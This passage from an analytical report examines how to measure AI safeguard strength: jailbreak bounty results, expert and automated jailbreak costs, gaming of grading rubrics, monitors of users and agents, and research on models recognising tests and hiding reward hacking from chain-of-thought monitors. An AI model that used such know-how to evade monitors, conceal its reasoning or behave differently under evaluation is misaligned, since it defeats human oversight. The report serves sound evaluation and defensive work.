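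Nobody won the contest, because none of the 113 reports submitted over two months had all ten answers with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports had more than six answers that met that standard. When the researchers required the full detail of an unprotected model, the best report had five answers, and the best attacker had six across all of their reports. Anthropic still paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes.

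The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based this on usage logs and adjusted it using the hours participants reported, but they warn that the adjustment may make the estimate too high. The total is about 26 hours per active participant, so the program was a much better test of what many people could each do in a few days than of what one team could do in a year.

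The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for any company to sell such a service. Any developer can make a break take more effort by refusing more requests, so a measure of effort should always come with the rate at which the safeguard blocks harmless requests.

Breadth matters because an attacker who gets six answers out of ten may still lack steps needed to make a weapon. If making one takes ten steps, and the attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each, the chance of getting all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a more elaborate version of this model and call it illustrative, since real steps are neither independent nor equally hard. An attacker might also find the missing steps elsewhere, such as in a library.

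### The public challenge

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, reports the later trial. From February 3 to 10, 2025, anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

| | First bounty program | Public challenge |
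|---|---|---|
| Participants | 405 invited, about 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Questions | Ten, on several kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Got every question answered | Nobody | Four |
| Fully universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Anthropic judged that only one of the four winners had used a universal method. It called another winner's method borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of the last answer and change the method for some other questions. The other two had no single method that met the contest's definition. Anthropic could fairly say that one person beat the system, but a critic could fairly count all four, since someone who wants eight answers may not care whether they all came from the same method.

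The average participant spent about 11 hours on the challenge. Anthropic points out that it was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real novice would have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have fixed them on a live service. But it announced the prizes only on the third day, so the classifiers may have held up early on partly because few people were seriously attacking them.

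### The 2026 successor and its new rules

Anthropic kept running bounty programs as it rebuilt the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four systems. Attackers tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. The paper defines a "high-risk vulnerability" as a single attack that gets more than five of the eight answered with half the detail an unprotected model would give.

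| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk breaks | Breaks per 1,000 queries | Breaks that got all eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0088 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0 |
| Final system, with a check on the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0 |

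The attackers who got all eight answers from the previous generation reported working an average of 27 hours. The one attacker who did so against the single classifier reported 100 hours.

The zero for the third system applies only to the people who entered the bounty program. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert attackers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

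Anthropic also changed the rules for the last two systems. It raised the top prize to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for narrower ones, and added a bonus for answers with at least 75% of an unprotected model's detail. It gave attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics, replaced four of the eight questions, and stopped deducting credits for queries. Bigger prizes and better feedback should produce more breaks. But smaller rewards for narrow attacks may have discouraged people from reporting a method that worked on only six questions, and no longer deducting credits may have led to more careless queries, which would lower the number of breaks per thousand queries. The fall in the last two rows therefore can't all be attributed to better classifiers.

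The counts are also very small. Assuming every query has the same independent chance of success, testers would find at most one break in 198,000 queries about half the time if the final system were as easy to break as the third, and still about 12% of the time at the previous generation's rate. The final system costs far less to run and may well be the strongest of the four, but one break is weak evidence for ranking it.

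Cunningham and colleagues also note that the final system had the longest minimum time to a break, 30 hours. The minimum tends to be shorter when there are more breaks. With only one break, it is the time the successful attacker took.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute measures how long its own specialists take to break a system, which avoids averaging over hundreds of people with different skills. In its best-known comparison, its red team tested two unnamed systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The team needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the older system and more than seven hours in the newer one, about 40 times as long. The attacks were similarly broad, succeeding on 98% and 89% of requests.

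Much of that difference depends on what attackers already knew. The testers found and applied a publicly known weakness to break the older system, but had to invent an attack for the newer one. If someone had already published a method that worked on the newer system, breaking it might also have taken 10 minutes. The 40-fold increase is still real progress, since closing published holes is part of a developer's job, but it comes from a single pair of systems and one heavily defended subject.

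Other comparisons by the AI Security Institute show that progress has been uneven. On one model, finding a universal jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for another kind of harmful request. Between two recent models from different companies, the time for biological misuse differed by about a factor of ten. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, took 20 minutes to break, while a well-defended model kept on its developer's servers took five hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, and the Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much work each company puts into its defenses.

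In April 2026, OpenAI reported that the Institute had needed six hours of expert work to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Six hours is slightly less than the earlier seven, but safeguards may still have improved, because cyber requests are harder to filter than biological ones. Security professionals make many of the same requests as attackers, for legitimate reasons.

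### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead gives the cost of breaking each model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques and used it to send several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same toolkit would spend to find a method that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

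Finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For cyber requests alone, $24 was enough to find an attack on Grok. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, over 240 times the $58 for Grok.

This comparison is fairer than one between separate bounty programs because all four models faced the same attacks under the same conditions. The low prices are more informative than the high ones, since FAR.AI did break Grok for $58, while the $14,000 is an estimate from a search that found nothing. A different search might succeed for less. FAR.AI says that its figures assume a low-effort attacker, and that a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models.

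The prices also leave out the work of building the toolkit. FAR.AI describes them as a measure of how hard an attack is to find, not what anyone would pay for one. Since an attacker can choose among models, whichever model is cheapest to break and capable enough for the task sets the price of misuse.

### Deciding what counts as a break

All of these figures depend on someone deciding that an attack has succeeded. A model may drop its refusal and then give a vague or useless answer, so it isn't enough to check whether it refused. Sharma and colleagues compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would give:

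1. They put the forbidden question to a model that its developers had trained to be helpful but not to refuse.
2. An AI model turned the resulting answers into a rubric, a list of the key information they contained.
3. Another AI model checked the attacker's answer against the rubric and gave it a score.
4. They divided that score by the average score of the unprotected model's answers.

The bounty program counted an attack as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's average score. If a rubric has 12 points and the unprotected model scores 10 on average, an attacker can succeed with any five points, even if the missing ones are essential. A rubric made from a model's own answers can also reward an attacker for repeating the model's mistakes.

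The success rate depends on the threshold for success. Anthropic's automated tests, which found a 4.4% success rate, used a lower threshold than the bounty program. An answer had to cover at least a quarter of the topics in an answer given without safeguards, and at least two distinct harmful topics. With a 75% threshold, the same attacks would probably have had a lower success rate.

Attackers found it easier to exploit the rubric than the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, then collected points for general chemistry or biology. Others got very long answers that matched rubric items because they covered so much. When Sharma and colleagues gave a sample of the attackers' prompts to a model with no safeguards, only about 16% produced an answer that passed. Refusal training reduced this to 14%, and the input and output classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%.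 The right baseline for the 0.5% is 16%, because most of these prompts failed even without safeguards.

Automatic graders also make simpler errors. In the public challenge, the grader was a version of Claude, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of all submissions. It fixed the errors and regraded submissions from the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth. Because there were only four winners, even a small error rate could have changed the main result.

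Testers also have to decide which failures to count against the safeguard. One report in the first bounty program seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a software fault that let users receive up to 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a break, because the classifier had worked. That is reasonable in a paper about classifiers, but the failure should count in a claim about the whole service, just as an interceptor that never leaves its silo counts as a miss.

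### Do jailbroken models lose ability?

Some jailbreaks make a model work in a disguised or roundabout way, which can make its answers worse. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax. It could be a second line of defense, since an attacker who gets past the filters might get a less capable assistant. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

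Newer models lose less of their performance when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while Claude Opus 4.6, set to think for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Scores fell more on questions that required a lot of reasoning than on those that required only recall.

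An attacker would choose a better jailbreak than the average one. The attack that most reliably evaded Anthropic's deployed classifiers reduced the scores of Opus 4.6 by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to assume in a safety case that a jailbreak will make the model less capable.

Their evidence has an important gap because the questions were multiple choice, while making a weapon or breaking into a network takes many connected steps. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task, some of the same jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. The tax may therefore still be substantial for the work that matters most. But on most of the question sets it shrank as models improved, so a developer who counts on it would need to measure it again for each new model.

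### Why a cost figure can collapse

A safe's rating assumes certain tools, and a new kind of drill can make it worthless overnight. Effort figures for AI safeguards have the same weakness. Let $M$ be the set of methods that attackers know, and $c(m)$ the cost of breaking the safeguard with method $m$. The cost of a break is then

$$C = \min_{m \in M} c(m).$$

A red team can estimate this only for the people it hired and the methods they thought of. Adding a method to $M$ can lower $C$ but never raise it, and one good method is enough to lower it, however many hours other people have spent on worse ones. This is why 3,700 hours of attempts by the public and seven hours by a specialist team can both be accurate figures for systems of similar strength.

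Sharing has the same effect. Suppose a method takes 1,000 hours to find and one hour to use. A lone attacker needs 1,001 hours, but if 100 people split the work of finding it, each needs only 11. Someone who reads about it online needs one. The developer's report may still list 1,000 hours, which is correct for the first attacker but 1,000 times too high for everyone after that. FAR.AI found that some of its successful attacks used building blocks that a person could find in about 15 minutes in public forums and code repositories.

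Automation can reduce the effort a break takes as sharply as sharing does. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) report in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that, after months of research, an automated attack got past leading classifiers from Anthropic and OpenAI for a few hundred dollars in queries, using accounts exempt from bans.

In 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, in which it tried to account for the risk of sharing. The scale scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can get hold of it. On the last measure, a method that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero. A jailbreak's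 severity rating can therefore rise when somebody posts it, even if the method and the model stay the same.

That is a sensible way to decide how urgently to respond, but a low score for a secret method can become out of date within hours if the method leaks. Developers would learn more by separately measuring how much effort it takes to find a method and how much it takes a novice to use one they have been given. They can estimate the second by giving their red team's best attack to people without jailbreak experience and timing them. If the novices need an hour, the developer knows how far the required effort would fall after a leak.

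Repairs can increase the effort a break takes, but the developer has to measure it again. After the break of GPT-5.5, which took six hours, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times. It reports that the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its other external red-team campaigns, but it already knew about those attacks. The Institute could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem, so there is no published figure for how long a new attack on the repaired system would have taken.

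## Testing monitors of users and of AI systems

Many of the effort figures above leave out the risk that a company will close the attacker's account. Davies and colleagues, for example, ran their automated attack from accounts exempt from bans. On an ordinary account, thousands of blocked messages would reveal an attacker, provided that a monitor was counting them.

To test a monitor of users, a tester can pay people to act as misusers and expect them to try hard. But when the monitor is for an AI system, the system may not try at all, or may behave differently because it is being tested.

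### What a monitor of users can catch

A filter that judges each exchange separately cannot distinguish one person sending 200 versions of a refused request from 200 people sending one version each. A monitor that keeps the account's history can detect the repeated search for a version that gets through, and most adaptive attacks depend on such a search. It can also catch someone who splits a forbidden project into questions that each look harmless.

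Weak evidence adds up across messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of ordinary users' messages touch on a sensitive subject, compared with 20% of misusers' messages. Each such message then multiplies the odds that the sender is a misuser by 20. If one user in 100,000 is a misuser, the odds after $k$ such messages in a row are

$$\frac{20^k}{99{,}999}.$$

After one message, the odds of misuse are about 1 to 5,000, which would not justify acting on the account. After four messages, the odds are 1.6 to 1 in favor of misuse.

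This calculation treats the messages as independent, but they usually aren't. A toxicologist who asks one question about poisons will probably ask dozens, and the monitor will flag them as quickly as it would flag a poisoner. The monitor therefore needs other evidence, such as repeated attempts to reword a refused request. A test of false alarms should include many people with good professional reasons for asking such questions, because a random sample of users will contain few of them.

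### One misuser in 100,000

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If one user in 100,000 is a misuser, the expected numbers are:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 1 | 0.9 |
| Everyone else | 99,999 | 1,000 |

The probability that a flagged user is a misuser is therefore

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.0009,$$

or about one in 1,100. The monitor has done something useful, since a flagged user is 90 times as likely to be a misuser as a random one. But a company that banned everyone it flagged would ban about 1,000 innocent people for each misuser. If employees spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, they would need 167 hours, about a month's work for one person.

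The same monitor can look very accurate in a test with 500 misusers and 500 ordinary users. It will flag about 450 of the misusers and five of the ordinary users, so 99% of its flags will be correct. That figure is accurate for the test, but it depends on half the users being misusers, which is not true of any real service. A test report should give the catch rate and the false-alarm rate separately, so that readers can work out what percentage of flags would be correct with a realistic share of misusers.

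For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about nine in a million. Testers would need many harmless accounts to verify a rate that low. A test on 10,000 of them would produce no false alarms about 91% of the time at that rate, and about 41% of the time at a rate ten times higher.

Further checks on the flagged accounts can reduce false alarms. If a second check also catches 90% of misusers and wrongly flags 1% of other people, and its errors are independent of the first monitor's, it leaves an average of 0.81 misusers and ten other people flagged. A third such check leaves 0.73 misusers and 0.1 other people, so most of the remaining flags are correct, although the system now misses more than a quarter of misusers. But the errors may not be independent, since the toxicologist might well fail all three checks for the same reason.

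The number of false alarms a company can accept also depends on what it does to the people it flags. It could send the flagged 1% of accounts through a slower and stricter filter with little harm to most users. It would need much better evidence to ban an account or call the police. In the hypothetical service that Clymer and colleagues describe, a person reviews incidents before the company reports anyone to the authorities.

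### Delays and multiple accounts

A monitor that reads the day's logs overnight can't stop someone who finished that afternoon. Testers should record how long the company takes to act, including any wait for a human reviewer, and how many useful answers the misuser has by then. If a misuser needs ten answers and gets one every two hours, they will have only three if the company bans them after six hours, but all ten if the ban takes 24 hours.

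The acceptable delay depends on the threat model. Clymer and colleagues count only attempts on which a novice spends more than two weeks, so a review that takes two days could still stop most of the work. They set a separate deadline of one month, a figure they call arbitrary, for the developer to fix the service when its overall risk is rising towards the limit.

Bans are awkward to test together with other safeguards. If a company keeps banning its red team, the testers spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results become erratic. Clymer and colleagues propose leaving the testers' accounts open, telling them each time they would have been banned, and adding a penalty to their recorded time. A separate red team works out the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. The total effort is then

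$$T = h + nb,$$

where $h$ is the time spent attacking, $n$ the number of bans and $b$ the time it takes to get a new account. With 40 hours of attacking, 12 bans and five hours per account, the total is 100 hours. If a new account takes ten minutes, it is only 42 hours. The same monitor, catching the same person 12 times, therefore adds either 60 hours or two, depending on the identity checks.

The formula assumes that the attacker uses one account at a time. Someone with 20 accounts can spread the work among them, and each will have a shorter and less suspicious history. To test for this, a company can give a red team several accounts, keep the monitor's operators from knowing which ones, and report how the catch rate changes with the number of accounts. It should also remeasure false alarms, because a monitor that links accounts by network address or payment card will also link colleagues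 and families.

Testers can't lawfully try everything a criminal would, such as buying stolen identities. Clymer and colleagues would use expert judgment to cover those strategies. That may be unavoidable, but it makes $b$ partly a matter of opinion. The true value of $b$ could also fall whenever someone starts selling verified accounts cheaply.

### When the AI system may be the opponent

Companies increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A monitor of such an agent is often another AI model. It may read the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works), or both. Researchers call an AI system monitorable to the extent that people can tell what it is doing from such evidence. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a similar definition.

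Written reasoning has been very useful for monitoring AI systems. In 2025, OpenAI used an ordinary model, GPT-4o, to check an AI agent for reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that earns a good score without doing the task properly. *CoT Monitoring* reports that this monitor did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. The agent often wrote out its plan to cheat.

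Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 tasks with chances to misbehave, and the monitor raises no alarm. If the agent did nothing wrong, the monitor had nothing to catch, and the monitor's owner should leave those tasks out of the monitor's record, as the Missile Defense Agency did with its May 2007 attempt. The tasks may still be evidence that the agent is well behaved, but even that is uncertain if the agent recognized the test.

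Models often recognize tests. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

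Recognizing a test doesn't always change behavior, and the evidence on when it does is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Telling the models the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative.

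Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found almost the opposite for six models. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but agents did much better when told the test's correct purpose and much worse when told a wrong one. The two findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also hinted at the purpose by saying that the benchmark measured behavior.

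Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was widest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Recognizing a test can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is, so a tester can't correct for it by marking down every good result.

### When training changes what the reasoning shows

Training can damage the evidence that a monitor relies on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that, at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts also accidentally penalized what a model wrote in its reasoning. By the end of the training run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

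Those percentages are shares of all shortcuts, and the total seems to have grown as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a passage from Google's safety report which adds that features of solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
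| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement, even though the problem grew by about a quarter and its hidden part roughly quadrupled.

The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. But in a similar run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

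*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training that rewards good-looking answers can change a model's reasoning even if developers never penalize the reasoning directly, because much of the same network usually produces both. If developers repeatedly use a monitor to find cheating, fix the training tasks that allowed it, and train again, they could also favor models whose cheating the monitor misses. A monitor used this way is therefore a poor independent test of the model.

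### Measuring how far models can be monitored

When a monitor flags nothing, there may be nothing to flag, or the monitor may have missed it. Researchers therefore also measure abilities that would let a model avoid showing its reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies how well a model can reason without writing anything down and how well it can control what it writes when it reasons in text.

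They found that silent reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th word of a text of $N$ words, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely words. Developers spend heavily on the first stage of training to lower this number, so silent reasoning tends to improve as models improve. Some changes to model architecture also improved silent reasoning. Control over written reasoning, by contrast, could increase with reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, and with training on text written by other models.

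OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent, but acknowledges that the two measures are imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write out every step.

In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported a change in the same direction, based on tests of models before release. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the comparison had reached problems estimated to take such a student about six minutes.

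Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers asked them to, but they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI tested this only with explicit instructions and gave no figure for how often models do it in ordinary use.

Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has more control over its reasoning than any current model. Cheng adds that nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for measuring such control didn't exist yet. A monitor's owner could have relied on the model's reasoning for months without knowing how much control the model had over it.

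AISI had predicted some of the decline in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report that drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI reported a marked decline for GPT-6 Astra.

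Monitors are still useful. AISI expects them to work when bad behavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, and many harmful projects take much more than 40 minutes of a student's work. But because of the decline, a monitor's test result applies only to the model it monitored, so a developer who uses the same monitor with a new model has to test the monitor again.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) offers a way to organize those tests. It lists five conditions that must all hold for monitoring of written reasoning to work, and proposes an indicator for each. The last condition is that the monitor catches the harm. If each condition held 90% of the time, independently of the others, monitoring would work only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. When several indicators get worse together, the paper recommends looking at the earliest condition to fail. In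 Google's accident, for instance, improving the monitor would have been the wrong fix, because the evidence had already disappeared from the reasoning.

### Stand-ins and realistic tests

If a model doesn't misbehave in a test, the testers can tell it or another model to play an opponent that pursues a harmful goal and tries to avoid detection. This gives the monitor something to catch and is the closest equivalent to a human red team. If the monitor misses something, the miss is easy to interpret because the testers know what the model did.

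However, the results depend on how well the stand-in is prepared. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports an AISI study in which the same monitor missed at most 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests but up to 23% when the stand-in was better prepared. A stand-in's failure to get past a monitor is therefore no better evidence that the monitor works than any other failed attack.

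Some models refuse when a test instructs them to misbehave. In one of AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, and AISI left those runs out of its success rate. Excluding refusals is right for measuring the monitor, but an estimate of how often the model causes harm should include them, so a report has to give the success rate both ways. A model that follows an instruction to misbehave may also misbehave differently from one that has developed goals its owners don't share.

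Measures of ordinary reasoning avoid this artificiality but do not include an opponent. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores whether a person can follow a model's reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. A falling score would be a useful early warning. A high score shows that the model reasons openly when it has no incentive to hide anything. The paper states that it does not check for text written to manipulate the measurement.

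Testers can also make a test harder for a model to recognize by copying files, tools and instructions from real use and removing obvious traps. To check whether this has worked, they often search the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. Such remarks are good evidence that the model noticed, but their absence is less reassuring than it used to be, because a model that can solve a 40-minute mathematics problem without writing out its reasoning can probably also notice a test without mentioning it.

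A better check is to compare an agent's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use. Hsu and Arnesen did this for decisions that agents face in both settings, such as how to respond to a warning or a restriction, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between the two. If an agent respects restrictions equally often in both, its test results are more believable for that kind of decision. This comparison works because agents run into restrictions every day. Serious sabotage should be very rare in real use, so there may be no real cases to compare with the tests.

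## Calculating what a run of passed tests shows

A safeguard that passes every test has a measured failure rate of zero, but its true rate may be higher, because a short run of tests can easily miss a rare failure. Statisticians have a quick way to calculate how much higher it could be.

### The rule of three

Suppose each test independently has the same probability $p$ of defeating the safeguard. The chance that $n$ tests in a row all pass is $(1-p)^n$. By convention, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

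$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A safeguard that has passed 300 tests could still fail 1% of the time, and one that has passed 30 could fail 10% of the time.

A failure rate of 1% is little comfort if the attacker can keep trying. Over 300 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of getting through at least once is

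$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The number 300 appears in both calculations because a failure rate that would go undetected in $n$ tests 5% of the time lets an attacker succeed at least once in $n$ attempts 95% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attacker with $m$ attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about $58m$ tests without a failure, or 17,500 for an attacker with 300 attempts.

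The attempts may not be independent. If the 1% consists of a few requests that always get through, an attacker who wants help with something else may never succeed. But an attacker who learns from each failure may need far fewer than 300 attempts.

### Attacks that the tests did not sample

The rule holds only if future attacks are drawn in the same way as the tests and the safeguard stays the same. An adaptive opponent deliberately breaks the first condition. Suppose 1% of the attacks that testers draw from use a method that always works. A run of 300 tests will probably include one of them and expose the weakness. But if the testers never thought of that method, it could still work every time after the safeguard had passed a million tests.

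Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven jailbreak safeguards, separately and together, on two small AI models, Vicuna and Llama-2. They used 100 harmful requests and ran each attack three times, for 300 attempts per safeguard. The strongest safeguard was a guard model, a classifier that checks both the prompt and the answer.

On Vicuna, a program that built prompts out of stock sentences beat the guard model in 3% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. The researchers then used an attacking AI model that read each reply and reworded its prompt. It succeeded in 19% of attempts, with an interval of 15.0% to 23.8%, even though it typically tried only 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first program. The first interval was a sound estimate for the first program, but an opponent who switched to the second method would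 have succeeded at more than three times its upper limit.

In the same study, the seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts on Llama-2, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed reported the result as "no successful attack found within the stated search budget" rather than as a failure rate of zero. The 1% is probably too optimistic, because the researchers attacked the same 100 requests three times. If the three runs on a request always ended the same way, there were effectively only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. The protected model was also unusable, because it refused all 500 harmless prompts in the study.

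Testers can come closer to meeting the rule's condition by counting attackers instead of attempts. In Anthropic's first bounty program, none of about 183 active participants got all ten forbidden questions answered. If future attackers resemble those participants and work about as long, the rule gives an upper bound of 1.6% on the share who would succeed. A rate that high would still mean about five successes among the 339 people who entered the later public challenge, where four got every answer. The challenge shows why a low success rate per person is not enough when hundreds of people are trying, though it doesn't confirm the bound, because the two trials had different rules.

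### How many intercept tests would be enough?

Some critics of missile defense have asked for 95% confidence that the system works 95% of the time. This would take 59 hits in a row, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 5%. With one miss, the number of tests rises to 93. The Union of Concerned Scientists meant roughly this when it said that dozens of tests are necessary to know the system's reliability.

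The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in 2016 that each test costs $200 million, so 59 tests would cost about $12 billion. At the past pace of 20 attempts in 24 years, they would take about 70 years. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons and missiles, did not object to the standard in principle but predicted that the program would never meet it, even at $100 million per test. The Navy does test the Trident II, a submarine-launched nuclear missile, on this scale, with an average of six flight tests a year and more than 150 successes by 2015. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that a defense against nuclear weapons should meet at least the standard set for the missiles that deliver them.

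The interceptors hit their targets in 12 of 20 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 81% for the hit rate. This assumes that all 20 attempts tested the same system, which they did not. In 2012, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, also found considerable uncertainty about the interceptors' reliability and thought the planned tests probably would not reduce that uncertainty much.

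The last four attempts all hit, which is encouraging, but four is a very small number. The rule of three is too rough for so few tests. The exact calculation gives

$$0.05^{1/4} \approx 0.47,$$

so a true hit rate as low as 47% is compatible with the run. The run also begins just after a miss, and anyone who picks the starting point that way will get a flattering result. Nor did the four tests use identical interceptors, since the agency had upgraded the kill vehicle between the 2014 and 2017 tests.

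This problem is hard to avoid because fixing a known fault, which should make the interceptor more reliable, also makes the earlier tests less relevant. GAO warned in 2010 that changing the interceptors already in service made it harder to know what they could do. The Pentagon agreed, but chose to keep fielding interceptors while testing them.

### Four interceptors and one warhead

In October 2017, President Trump told Fox News that the United States had missiles that could knock out another missile "97 percent of the time". According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Hyping US Missile Defense Capabilities Could Have Grave Consequences*, this kind of claim rests on a calculation with four interceptors, each with a 60% chance of hitting. The warhead gets through only if all four miss:

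$$1 - 0.4^4 \approx 97\%.$$

Officials had used similar arithmetic before the system was in service. In 2003 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that the system would be about 90% effective against a North Korean missile. Kadish, then head of the Missile Defense Agency, defended the estimate "on a pure math basis", in remarks quoted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. His example used six interceptors, each with at most a 50% chance of success. Six interceptors would reach 90% even if each had only a 32% chance.

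The arithmetic is correct if the misses are independent. But the interceptors share designs, and they rely on the same radars and similar stored data about how a warhead should look. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the enemy's decoys fool all four alike. The chance of stopping the warhead is then

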